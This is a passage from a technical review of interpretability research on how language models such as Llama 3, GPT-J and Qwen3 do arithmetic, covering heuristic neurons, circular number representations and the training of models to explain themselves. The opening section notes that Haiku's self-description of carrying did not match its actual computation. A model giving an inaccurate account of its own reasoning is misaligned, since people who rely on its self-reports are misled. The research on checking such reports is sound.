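*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a minimal standard for a genuine self-report, which is that the internal state it describes must help cause the report. Haiku's reply about carrying probably fails this standard, because Haiku does not appear to have carried anything.

Models can learn to explain their own computations better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. In one task, they patched activity from "Rome is the capital of" into sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and trained a model to say whether the patch would change the output and, if so, to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice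 questions and trained the model to predict what it would answer without the hint. The hint task is similar to the cosine case, where an honest account of the calculation would have had to mention the user's 4.

They wanted to explain Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The figures are the percentages of fully correct explanations.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching | Hints |
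|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |

Without training, Qwen3-8B said that the hint made a difference only 8.6% of the time, although it did so in roughly half the cases. Training made the explanations far more accurate, and Qwen3-8B learned to explain itself better than Llama did. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internal workings. (Strictly, the trained model was describing a frozen copy of its earlier self.)

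Their third task complicates this conclusion, because being similar to the model under study seemed to matter more than being that exact model. Models had to describe what activated particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on itself, while its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' internal activity.

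*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) concludes that a model's advantage at explaining itself needn't involve introspection in the psychological sense. The advantage follows from the architecture, because a model's internal activity is already in the format it uses, while any other model first has to learn a translation. This seems right about the word "introspection", but it matters less for someone who only wants to know how a model got its answer, because a report can be accurate whatever the source of the advantage.

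Training might just replace one stock explanation with another. A model trained on graphs like the one for 36 + 59 could learn to write "rough size and last digit" after every sum, including those it solved some other way. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence against this. After models were trained on fixed explanations, their behaviour drifted away from what those explanations described. The models' own descriptions matched their actual behaviour better than they matched the training explanations, even though nobody had trained them on the drift.

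*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tracked such learning over time. Models became good at making decisions long before they could report faithfully on them, and then the faithful reports appeared suddenly. The children Siegler studied also used the shortcut before they reported it, though this resemblance does not show whether the causes are alike.

Li and colleagues tested factual sentences and multiple-choice questions, not sums. To train a model to describe its own addition, researchers would need to know how it actually did many sums, and they would have to learn this from the kind of tracing that showed Haiku's reply was inaccurate. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must still check a model's self-descriptions against more rigorous methods.

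## Llama 3 subtracting 68 from 226 with many small rules

The graph for 36 + 59 describes one sum in one model. Nikankin and colleagues looked for what many problems have in common, using models that anyone can download and inspect. They concluded that these models combine many partial rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than running a robust algorithm or recalling memorised answers. Haiku's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" would count as two such rules. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of neurons that implement rules like these, and their running example was 226 − 68 = 158.

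The study covered Llama 3 8B, the larger Llama 3 70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all without extra training on arithmetic. Every problem applied one of the four basic operations to two numbers, and each number and the answer was a single token. For 226 − 68, a model therefore had to produce all of 158 at once. The column method needs two borrows, taking 8 from 16 to leave 8 and 6 from 11 to leave 5, with 1 hundred remaining.

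The models differed greatly in ability. These are their percentages of correct answers for numbers up to 300.

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The division figures overstate the weaker models' ability, because division here ignores remainders and half of the problems have the answer 0. Pythia and GPT-J mostly fail at subtraction, so only the two Llamas provide evidence about how a model subtracts well.

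### From a whole model to 200 neurons per layer

To find the parts that matter, the researchers patched one component (an attention head or an MLP) at a time, from an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17 into 226 − 68. If that component matters, 158 should become less probable and 38 more probable. They combined the two changes into one number,

E = ½ × [(P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158)],

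where P is a probability before the patch and P′ the same probability after it. They averaged E over many problems that the model answered correctly.

In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for subtraction, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the six subtraction heads are used in all four operations. The important heads and the MLPs together form the circuit that kept 96% of the model's performance. That figure is based on how close the correct answer's score comes to the highest score, so it is not a percentage of correct answers.

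The first layer's MLP adds facts about each number before attention brings the two together. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards use these facts to build the answer. When the researchers patched the neurons in these later MLPs one by one, few had much effect. For each operation, the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the circuit working. That is 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. Many of them matter for only some operations. On average, 54% of the neurons that mattered for either of two operations mattered for both.

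### Five kinds of rule

The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, much like the operand plots for Haiku. Many of the plots had a pattern that a person can name. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of answers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the patterns into five types:

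- Range: one of the numbers, or the result, lies within certain limits, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder: one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a given remainder on division, as when the result is a multiple of 8.
- Digit pattern: certain digits are in certain places. One neuron in the last layer is active for sums with a 5 in the tens place, and the ten numbers it favours most are 250 to 259.
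- Equal numbers: both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such a neuron raises the score of 0.
- Several results: the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type applies only to division.

Neurons that depend on both numbers tend to directly raise the scores of answers that fit. A neuron that depends on only one number usually can't do this, because knowing that 226 is even, for example, isn't enough to determine the result. Instead, its output often contains information for later layers.

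A program labelled the neurons. Suppose 2,000 problems satisfy the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". The program finds the 2,000 problems on which a neuron is most active, and if at least 60% of them satisfy the rule, the neuron gets that label. For rules that directly raise the scores of answers, the program ranks problems by the neuron's activity multiplied by the score its output gives the correct answer. A neuron can have several labels, and 91% of the important neurons got at least one.

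The 60% threshold is a weak test for broad rules. Half of all first numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would match that rule about 50% of the time. For a rule about the last digit, the chance rate is about 10%, so a 60% match is much stronger evidence. The researchers had no true labels to check against, so they chose the threshold by estimating the errors by hand. They also acknowledge that they looked for the kinds of rules people find natural.

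### How small contributions add up to 158

Each rule fits many answers, but adding up the rules' contributions to the scores can single out one. The table below shows this with four rules of the kinds above. Each rule gives one point to every answer that fits it. In the model, the contributions differ in size and come from many more neurons.

| Answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
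|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

158 is the only number that satisfies all four rules, though no single rule is enough to identify it. Some of the rules can be removed without changing the answer. For example, 158 still has the highest score, with three points, without the rule about the tens place. But if the rule about the last digit is removed, 158 ties with 152 and 155.

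### Removing the rules

If the model works like this, removing one kind of rule should reduce accuracy only to a limited extent, and mostly on problems that fit the rule. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero and retested the model on 100 problems that fitted the label and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on the others. The researchers attribute the modest drop to overlap between rules and to neurons that stay inactive on some of the problems their label covers.

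A second experiment tested individual problems. For 226 − 68, the researchers used the numbers and the answer to work out which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply, so they could use the rules alone to predict which neurons a problem depended on. This is the best evidence in the study, because a large enough collection of rules can fit nearly any behaviour, but it is harder to predict correctly which removals will cause errors.

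Neither experiment shows how the neuron in layer 24 detects that the result lies between 150 and 180. It might combine the rough sizes of 226 and 68, which would be a step in working out the answer. But a simple probe can read the correct answer from the stream well before layer 24, so the neuron may be responding to an answer that earlier layers have mostly worked out, and strengthening it. Removing the neuron would lower the score of 158 in either case. Some of the 3,200 neurons may be doing the subtraction, while others only help turn its result into a token.

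### Wrong answers and earlier stages of training

Llama 3 8B gets about 4% of these subtractions wrong. The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the score of the correct answer. The model therefore seems to have the relevant rules for these problems, but some of them are too weak or stay inactive when they should apply. The difference was small, so this explains the errors only roughly. The explanation could be checked by looking at the wrong answers, which should also satisfy many of the same rules if it is right. For 226 − 68, the model should then answer 148 or 168 much more often than 731.

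Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so they could analyse it at intervals from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, the rule neurons that remained at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution from rule neurons. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

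On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that another mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely, and describe a "current lack of an arithmetic algorithm" in language models. That conclusion is reasonable for Pythia, but Pythia never learned to subtract. It gets 4% of subtractions right at the end of its training, so its results can't show whether better models go on to replace their rules with something else.

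### Whether combined rules can be an algorithm

The study never formally defines "algorithm". It asks whether models have "robust reusable algorithms" and gives a child's column method as the example. Its wording shows that the researchers expect an algorithm to be one coherent procedure that generalises to new problems without errors. They found an unordered combination of unrelated rules that sometimes fails.

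Llama 3's rules are unordered and each fits many answers, but rules like that can still subtract exactly, as a standard result in number theory shows. Suppose one group of neurons detected the result's remainder after division by 7, another did the same for 11, and a third for 13. For 158, the remainders are 4, 4 and 2. No other whole number from 0 to 1,000 has these three remainders, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. The remainders of the result can also be calculated from those of the two original numbers. Divided by 7, 226 leaves 2 and 68 leaves 5, and 2 − 5 = −3, which becomes 4 after adding 7. So three unordered rules, each of which fits dozens of answers, would solve every subtraction in the study without error. Most mathematicians would call this an algorithm, and the study looked for remainder rules of this type.

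The example shows that success depends on how exact the rules are and whether together they always leave one answer, though nothing suggests that Llama 3 uses exactly these three rules. Llama 3's rules fall short on both counts, but not by much, since the model gets 96% of subtractions right. Remainder rules can also be described with positions on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add in this way, so the two descriptions may concern the same mechanism.

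A fixed set of remainder rules stops working above some limit, unlike the column method. A study that uses only single-token numbers cannot test for this limit, because Llama 3 has no single token for a number above 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that split numbers into digits might give different results.

Baeumel and colleagues, who changed single digits of an answer by swapping groups of neurons, conclude that rule neurons may be a manifestation of digit-by-digit processing "rather than an alternative to" it, although they call the analysis preliminary. They examined the neurons most sensitive to each digit and found the same kinds of pattern as in the rules. A neuron for results between 900 and 999, which all have a 9 in the hundreds place, belonged to the group for the hundreds digit, and one for even results belonged to the group for the units.

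This works less well for a rule about results between 150 and 180, which can have a 5, 6, 7 or 8 in the tens place, or for one about the remainder after division by 7, which depends on every digit. The digit groups were also very large. In Llama 3 8B, they contained on average 60% of the neurons in a layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 200 neurons per layer. And the groups don't seem to handle carries. When Baeumel and colleagues took the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 and put it into 347 + 231 = 578, the answer that gained most was 572, not 582, which would have included the carry. Something outside the digit groups must therefore adjust the tens. A rule about the size of the whole result could do this, like the rough pathway in Haiku.

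Both descriptions may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and several different algorithms matched its internal activity under intervention. Showing that one description fits is therefore weak evidence against the others, whether the claim is that Llama 3 has a digit-by-digit procedure or that it has no algorithm.

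The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. On their account, a model's understanding depends on whether it has sound mechanisms, whether these become active when they should, and whether they control the output. This standard doesn't require one coherent procedure, so having many rules is not a defect. The analysis of wrong answers suggests that Llama 3 falls short on the last two conditions, because it had rules that fitted the problem but they did not raise the right answer's score enough.

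### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues wanted an algorithm to be reusable, but they tested only problems written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. The model could have a separate mechanism for each form, or one mechanism that works better in some forms than in others.

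The researchers ranked the important neurons for each form separately and compared the lists. The lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the forms share a small set of important neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one form. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the performance once the lists included 100 to 500 neurons per layer.

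Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one form and failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit for the different forms, and that the failures come from how active the circuit's neurons are.

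The repairs don't show that the neurons work by rules. In the successful run these neurons already contain the answer in some form, so copying their activity should transfer it whatever method produced it. The neurons' labels are more relevant, but the results are mixed. Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons separately for each of the three forms, using the method of Nikankin and colleagues. Only 30.6% had exactly the same set of rule types in all three, and for subtraction only 23.5%. Chance would give about 1% for subtraction, so the agreement is real, and an exact match is a strict test when a neuron can have several labels. Still, the abstract's statement that shared neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families" is too strong. There is good evidence that the neurons are reusable, but much weaker evidence that each applies one fixed rule everywhere.

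### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Heuristics are easier to distinguish from exact methods in comparison than in arithmetic. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They define a heuristic as a rule that, used alone, gives a wrong answer for at least one possible input. "The larger number is the larger quantity" is a heuristic because it picks 110 cm. "The larger unit is the larger quantity" is also a heuristic because, although it correctly picks 1.2 m over 110 cm, it also picks 1.2 m over 300 cm.

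The exact answer depends on a margin that combines both facts. With logarithms to base 10, it is

log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04,

where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of the two units in metres. A negative margin means that the second quantity is larger. The models did well when the margin was far from zero and much worse when it was close.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that were close, the exact margin explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences, while two crude facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Over all comparisons, the margin explained 69% and the two facts explained 82%. The researchers also changed the model's internal activity, and they steered its answers best by targeting the difference between the numbers and the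 difference between the units.

But the exact margin is the sum of those two differences, so although each is only a heuristic when used alone, adding them with equal weight always gives the right answer. The model errs, seemingly because it relies on coarse versions of the differences, closer to "larger or smaller" than to "1.96 larger". For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the coarse versions point in opposite directions and don't determine the answer. The steering test can't distinguish coarse from exact versions, because the researchers used the exact sum to predict the answer each change should produce. The case for heuristics therefore rests mainly on the predictions of the model's preferences.

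Sasaki and colleagues warn that exact computation may coexist with heuristics in the same model. They saw something like this in the written working of a Qwen3 model trained to reason at length. The model often converted units correctly, but on easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger.

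## GPT-J adding with numbers placed on circles

A rule such as "the result ends in 5" depends only on a remainder, here the one after division by 10. As numbers rise, their remainders repeat like the hours on a clock, and they can be added the same way hours are. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the hand turns by the angle for 10 and then by the angle for 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that GPT-J adds in this way. Nikankin and colleagues had found that the same model used a bag of heuristics. If both are right, rules that look unrelated when neurons are examined one at a time can be parts of one procedure.

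To place a number n on a circle of period T, a network gives it the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

which return to the same point every T numbers. Researchers call such coordinates Fourier features. On a circle of period 10, each step is 36°. The number 36 sits at 216°, along with every other number ending in 6, and 59 sits at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of numbers ending in 5.

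The network has only the coordinates, and adding those doesn't add the angles. For that it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With the coordinates of 36 and 59, the first identity gives (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1 and the second gives 0. These are the coordinates of the point at 180°. Both identities multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. An ordinary MLP neuron adds up its inputs and can't directly multiply them, so it is hard to say how a model could carry out this step.

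### Small networks trained only on remainders

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

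The trained network places each number on five circles. On circle k, each step is k/113 of a full turn, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network combines the positions of a and b into a position for a + b, then scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of the five values

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

All five scores are 1 when c is correct, and only the correct answer scores high on every circle. On a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on circle 14 but −0.99 on circle 35.

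This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

This network replaced memorised answers with a general method, a change that Nikankin and colleagues did not see in Pythia. The circles formed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums, and its accuracy on those sums jumped as training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which memorisation and the general method compete, and a penalty on large weights favours whichever needs smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted that a network could also return to memorising.

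### The Clock and the Pizza

Turning one number's position by the other's angle became known as the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described another procedure in similar networks trained on remainders after division by 59. It uses the point halfway between the two numbers' positions, which a network can find by addition alone. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to detect the line closest to the midpoint. The procedure is called the Pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices.

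The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4 o'clock, but their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. If w is the angle of one step, the Clock gives answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero for opposite numbers. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

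Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock method, since attention can multiply, and networks with a fixed attention pattern tended to use the Pizza method. Many networks fitted neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed numbers on clear circles.

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are two different procedures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed whole groups of neurons together in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the midpoint pattern in the Clock network as well, and concluded that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both networks combine several approximate remainders, much as exact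 remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 would identify 158. In the Pizza network, one group of neurons responds similarly to numbers about 3.9 apart, although no whole number near 4 divides 59.

Researchers disagreed about the procedure these one-layer networks use, even though they could inspect every part of them. GPT-J is much larger, with 28 layers and 16,384 MLP neurons in each layer.

### Rough size and remainders in GPT-2

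A network trained on remainders doesn't have to track how large a sum is, but a network doing ordinary addition does. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model computes both the remainder and the size. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then got 99.74% of a separate set of test sums right.

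The researchers drew each attention or MLP component's effect on the scores as a curve over all possible answers and split the curves into waves. Slow waves favour answers of about the right size. Fast waves, with periods of about 10 or less, favour answers with the right remainder. In the example, whose answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers. The researchers then filtered out slow or fast waves and measured accuracy:

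| Filtered component | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model gave answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. This closely matches Haiku's two pathways, though the model and method were different. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention mainly supplies the remainders. The claim about size is well supported. But removing fast waves from the MLPs as well as from attention lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%, so the MLPs must supply much of the remainder information too.

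Between layers 20 and 30, the model's leading answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one, which the researchers took as a sign that the model gradually refines its answer. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) questions this, because probes designed for wave patterns could read sums more precisely in the early layers of other models. That finding isn't conclusive, since the probes may have computed the sums themselves.

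The circles came from training on text rather than training on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the sums from scratch, it reached 94.4% accuracy, showed no fast waves, and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when it was given the number embeddings (the initial list of numbers for each number token) from a model already trained on text.

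### Four circles and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested language models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, without giving them extra training on arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. GPT-J had got only 23% right on the additions that Nikankin and colleagues set, but those included numbers up to 300, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's prompt also told GPT-J to output only a number. They analyzed GPT-J in detail because its MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's.

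The researchers recorded GPT-J's activity for each number after the first layer. It showed strong repeating patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10, and one direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in order, like points on a ruler. They added a period of 100, partly because it was prominent and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their description of a number n therefore has nine entries, n itself and a cosine and sine for each period:

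helix(n) = C × [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)].

C is a fitted matrix that converts the nine entries into activity in the residual stream. The name "helix" comes from the case of one circle and a line, where increasing numbers trace a shape like a spiral staircase.

For 36 + 59, the angles on the four circles are as follows, leaving out full turns.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | Numbers at that position |
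|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195, 295, … |

This method involves no carrying. On the circle of 10, 6 + 9 ends at 5 because a full turn removes the ten. On the circle of 100, the model adds 36 and 59 as whole numbers and reaches 95. Since 195 falls at the same point on that circle, the line is needed only to distinguish the two.

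### Testing the helix

To test whether GPT-J uses these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched them in. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activity with the fitted helix for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. These are the largest effects at any layer:

| Activity patched in | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The original activity | 8.34 |
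| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| General-purpose summary, also nine entries | 6.13 |
| Polynomial, also nine entries | 3.09 |

Nine entries chosen for their meaning recovered 86% of the effect of the full activity, which has 4,096 entries. They did better than the nine that capture the most variation, regardless of meaning. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, but not when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix from the stream did about as much damage as removing all of the number's activity at that layer. This is strong evidence that GPT-J reads its inputs from these positions when it adds.

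The helix was nearly as good for subtracting 23. It did worse than the general-purpose summary for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the model probably stores something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the sum through the layers. According to their account, GPT-J:

1. places 36 and 59 on helices at their own tokens;
2. copies both helices to the last token with a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14;
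3. builds the helix for 95, mainly in the MLPs of layers 14 to 18;
4. turns that helix into scores for the possible answers, mainly in the MLPs of layers 19 to 27.

At the last token, patching in only the helix for the answer worked better at some layers than patching in a general-purpose summary with 27 entries. The researchers also found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the model's total, were enough to get 80% of the sums right when the rest were set to their averages. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with fitted cosine formulas kept about 75% of the performance.

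### The step that remains unexplained

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs turn the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. They suppose that the model uses the angle-addition identities. This step is what would make the procedure a Clock, yet they treat the presence of the answer's helix as compelling evidence for a Clock in all three models.

I think most readers of the Pizza work would say that goes too far, because other methods would produce the same helix. A Pizza also ends with the answer's position on a circle, and a lookup table could too. For example, Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 and a feature for 7 + 8 could both add the point at 180° on the circle of 10. In all of these cases, patching in the helix for 95 would raise the score of 95. Testing sums such as 31 + 56 might distinguish a Pizza from a Clock. Because 1 and 6 are opposite each other on the circle of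 10, a Pizza would produce hardly any signal on that circle, while a Clock would produce a full one.

The circles overlap with other descriptions of addition. If a neuron peaks whenever a + b ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues would label it with a rule about the last digit. *Addition in Four Movements* cites work by Levy and Geva in which separate groups of neurons encode each decimal digit. The circle of period 10 similarly stores the last digit. The helix is a simpler description because it uses the same four periods for thousands of neurons, whereas Nikankin and colleagues matched each neuron to its own rules. This makes it more plausible that the neurons form one system, though the fitted version still loses a quarter of the performance.

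The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at adding. Patching in the answer's helix had less effect there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified methods because of its "gated" MLPs. But a gated MLP multiplies pairs of values, as the identities require, so one might have expected it to suit the unmodified method. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 neurons in this model that do add on circles.

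### Errors of ten

More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers were numbers rather than other text. Of those, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Forgetting the carry could produce an answer that is ten too low, such as 85 for 36 + 59. If that were the cause, these errors should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference, and looked for the cause in the final step, where the model turns the helix into scores.

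The circles may explain why that step would produce such errors. Suppose that each circle scores each possible answer by the cosine of the answer's angular distance from 95, and that all four scores count equally (in GPT-J they surely don't).

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
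| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

85 and 105 come far closer to having the highest score than 94 does. The model's real scores also showed a strong period of 10. They were generally higher for smaller answers, which would explain why 85 is a more common error than 105.

Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers on their sums were off by a multiple of ten, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2 and all of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could not inspect the internals of the last three models, and mistakes in carrying would also produce errors of ten, so this is only weak evidence that those models use circles.

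### How far the circles reach

Placing numbers on circles leaves room for error. On the circle of 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so an error of up to 18° leaves the last digit unchanged. The last digit then limits the candidates on the circle of 100 to numbers that differ by ten, which are also 36° apart. The position on that circle can therefore be off by up to 5 in either direction, the same margin as in Haiku's rough estimate.

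If GPT-J added using only positions along a line, its result would have to fall within half a unit of the correct sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, and the fit was excellent (R² = 0.997, where 1 is perfect). But adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself gets over 80% of them right. By a rough calculation, such a fit still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, which is enough to make most sums wrong.

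In principle, adding by rotating positions on a circle is a general procedure that works for every pair of numbers on the circle, including pairs that never appeared in training. Some digital hardware also calculates with remainders, for practical reasons. A circle of period 1,000 would extend the procedure to three digits with the same tolerance of 18°, and each further digit would need one more circle, but a model has only the circles it learned in training.

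The evidence for GPT-J's circles covers only the numbers from 0 to 99. The study stopped there because the model's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. All three models did worse as the numbers grew. A number that spans several tokens also requires something else, such as a way to combine the parts. Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of a long number a small Llama model holds at the number's last token. Their probes recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time, but did much worse once numbers exceeded three tokens, or about a billion.

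The 10,000 sums also do not show that GPT-J generalises to new ones, since most of them may have appeared in its training text. The evidence against plain recall comes from the interventions, which support the account of how GPT-J stores numbers much more strongly than any particular account of how it adds them.

### Why separately trained models share these circles

Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families and found that they all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated where such agreement comes from. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word-embedding methods, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A peak can therefore arise simply from how often people write certain numbers.

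Adding depends on whether the model can tell the remainders apart. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same text and tested whether simple probes could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored at chance, because numbers with the same last digit were too scattered. The researchers proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such probes to succeed. They name Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues among those who inferred too much from peaks, although all four researchers on the latter study also worked on this one. Both earlier studies had also removed frequencies and measured how much performance dropped, so their conclusions don't rest on peaks alone.

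Fu and colleagues altered the training text to see what teaches a transformer last digits. Swapping numbers between passages reduced the score from 85 to 29, and allowing only one number in each training sequence reduced it to 45. So models seem to learn last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance, so text-trained models are unlikely to start from remainders after division by numbers like 7, 11 and 13, which could be used to solve 226 − 68.

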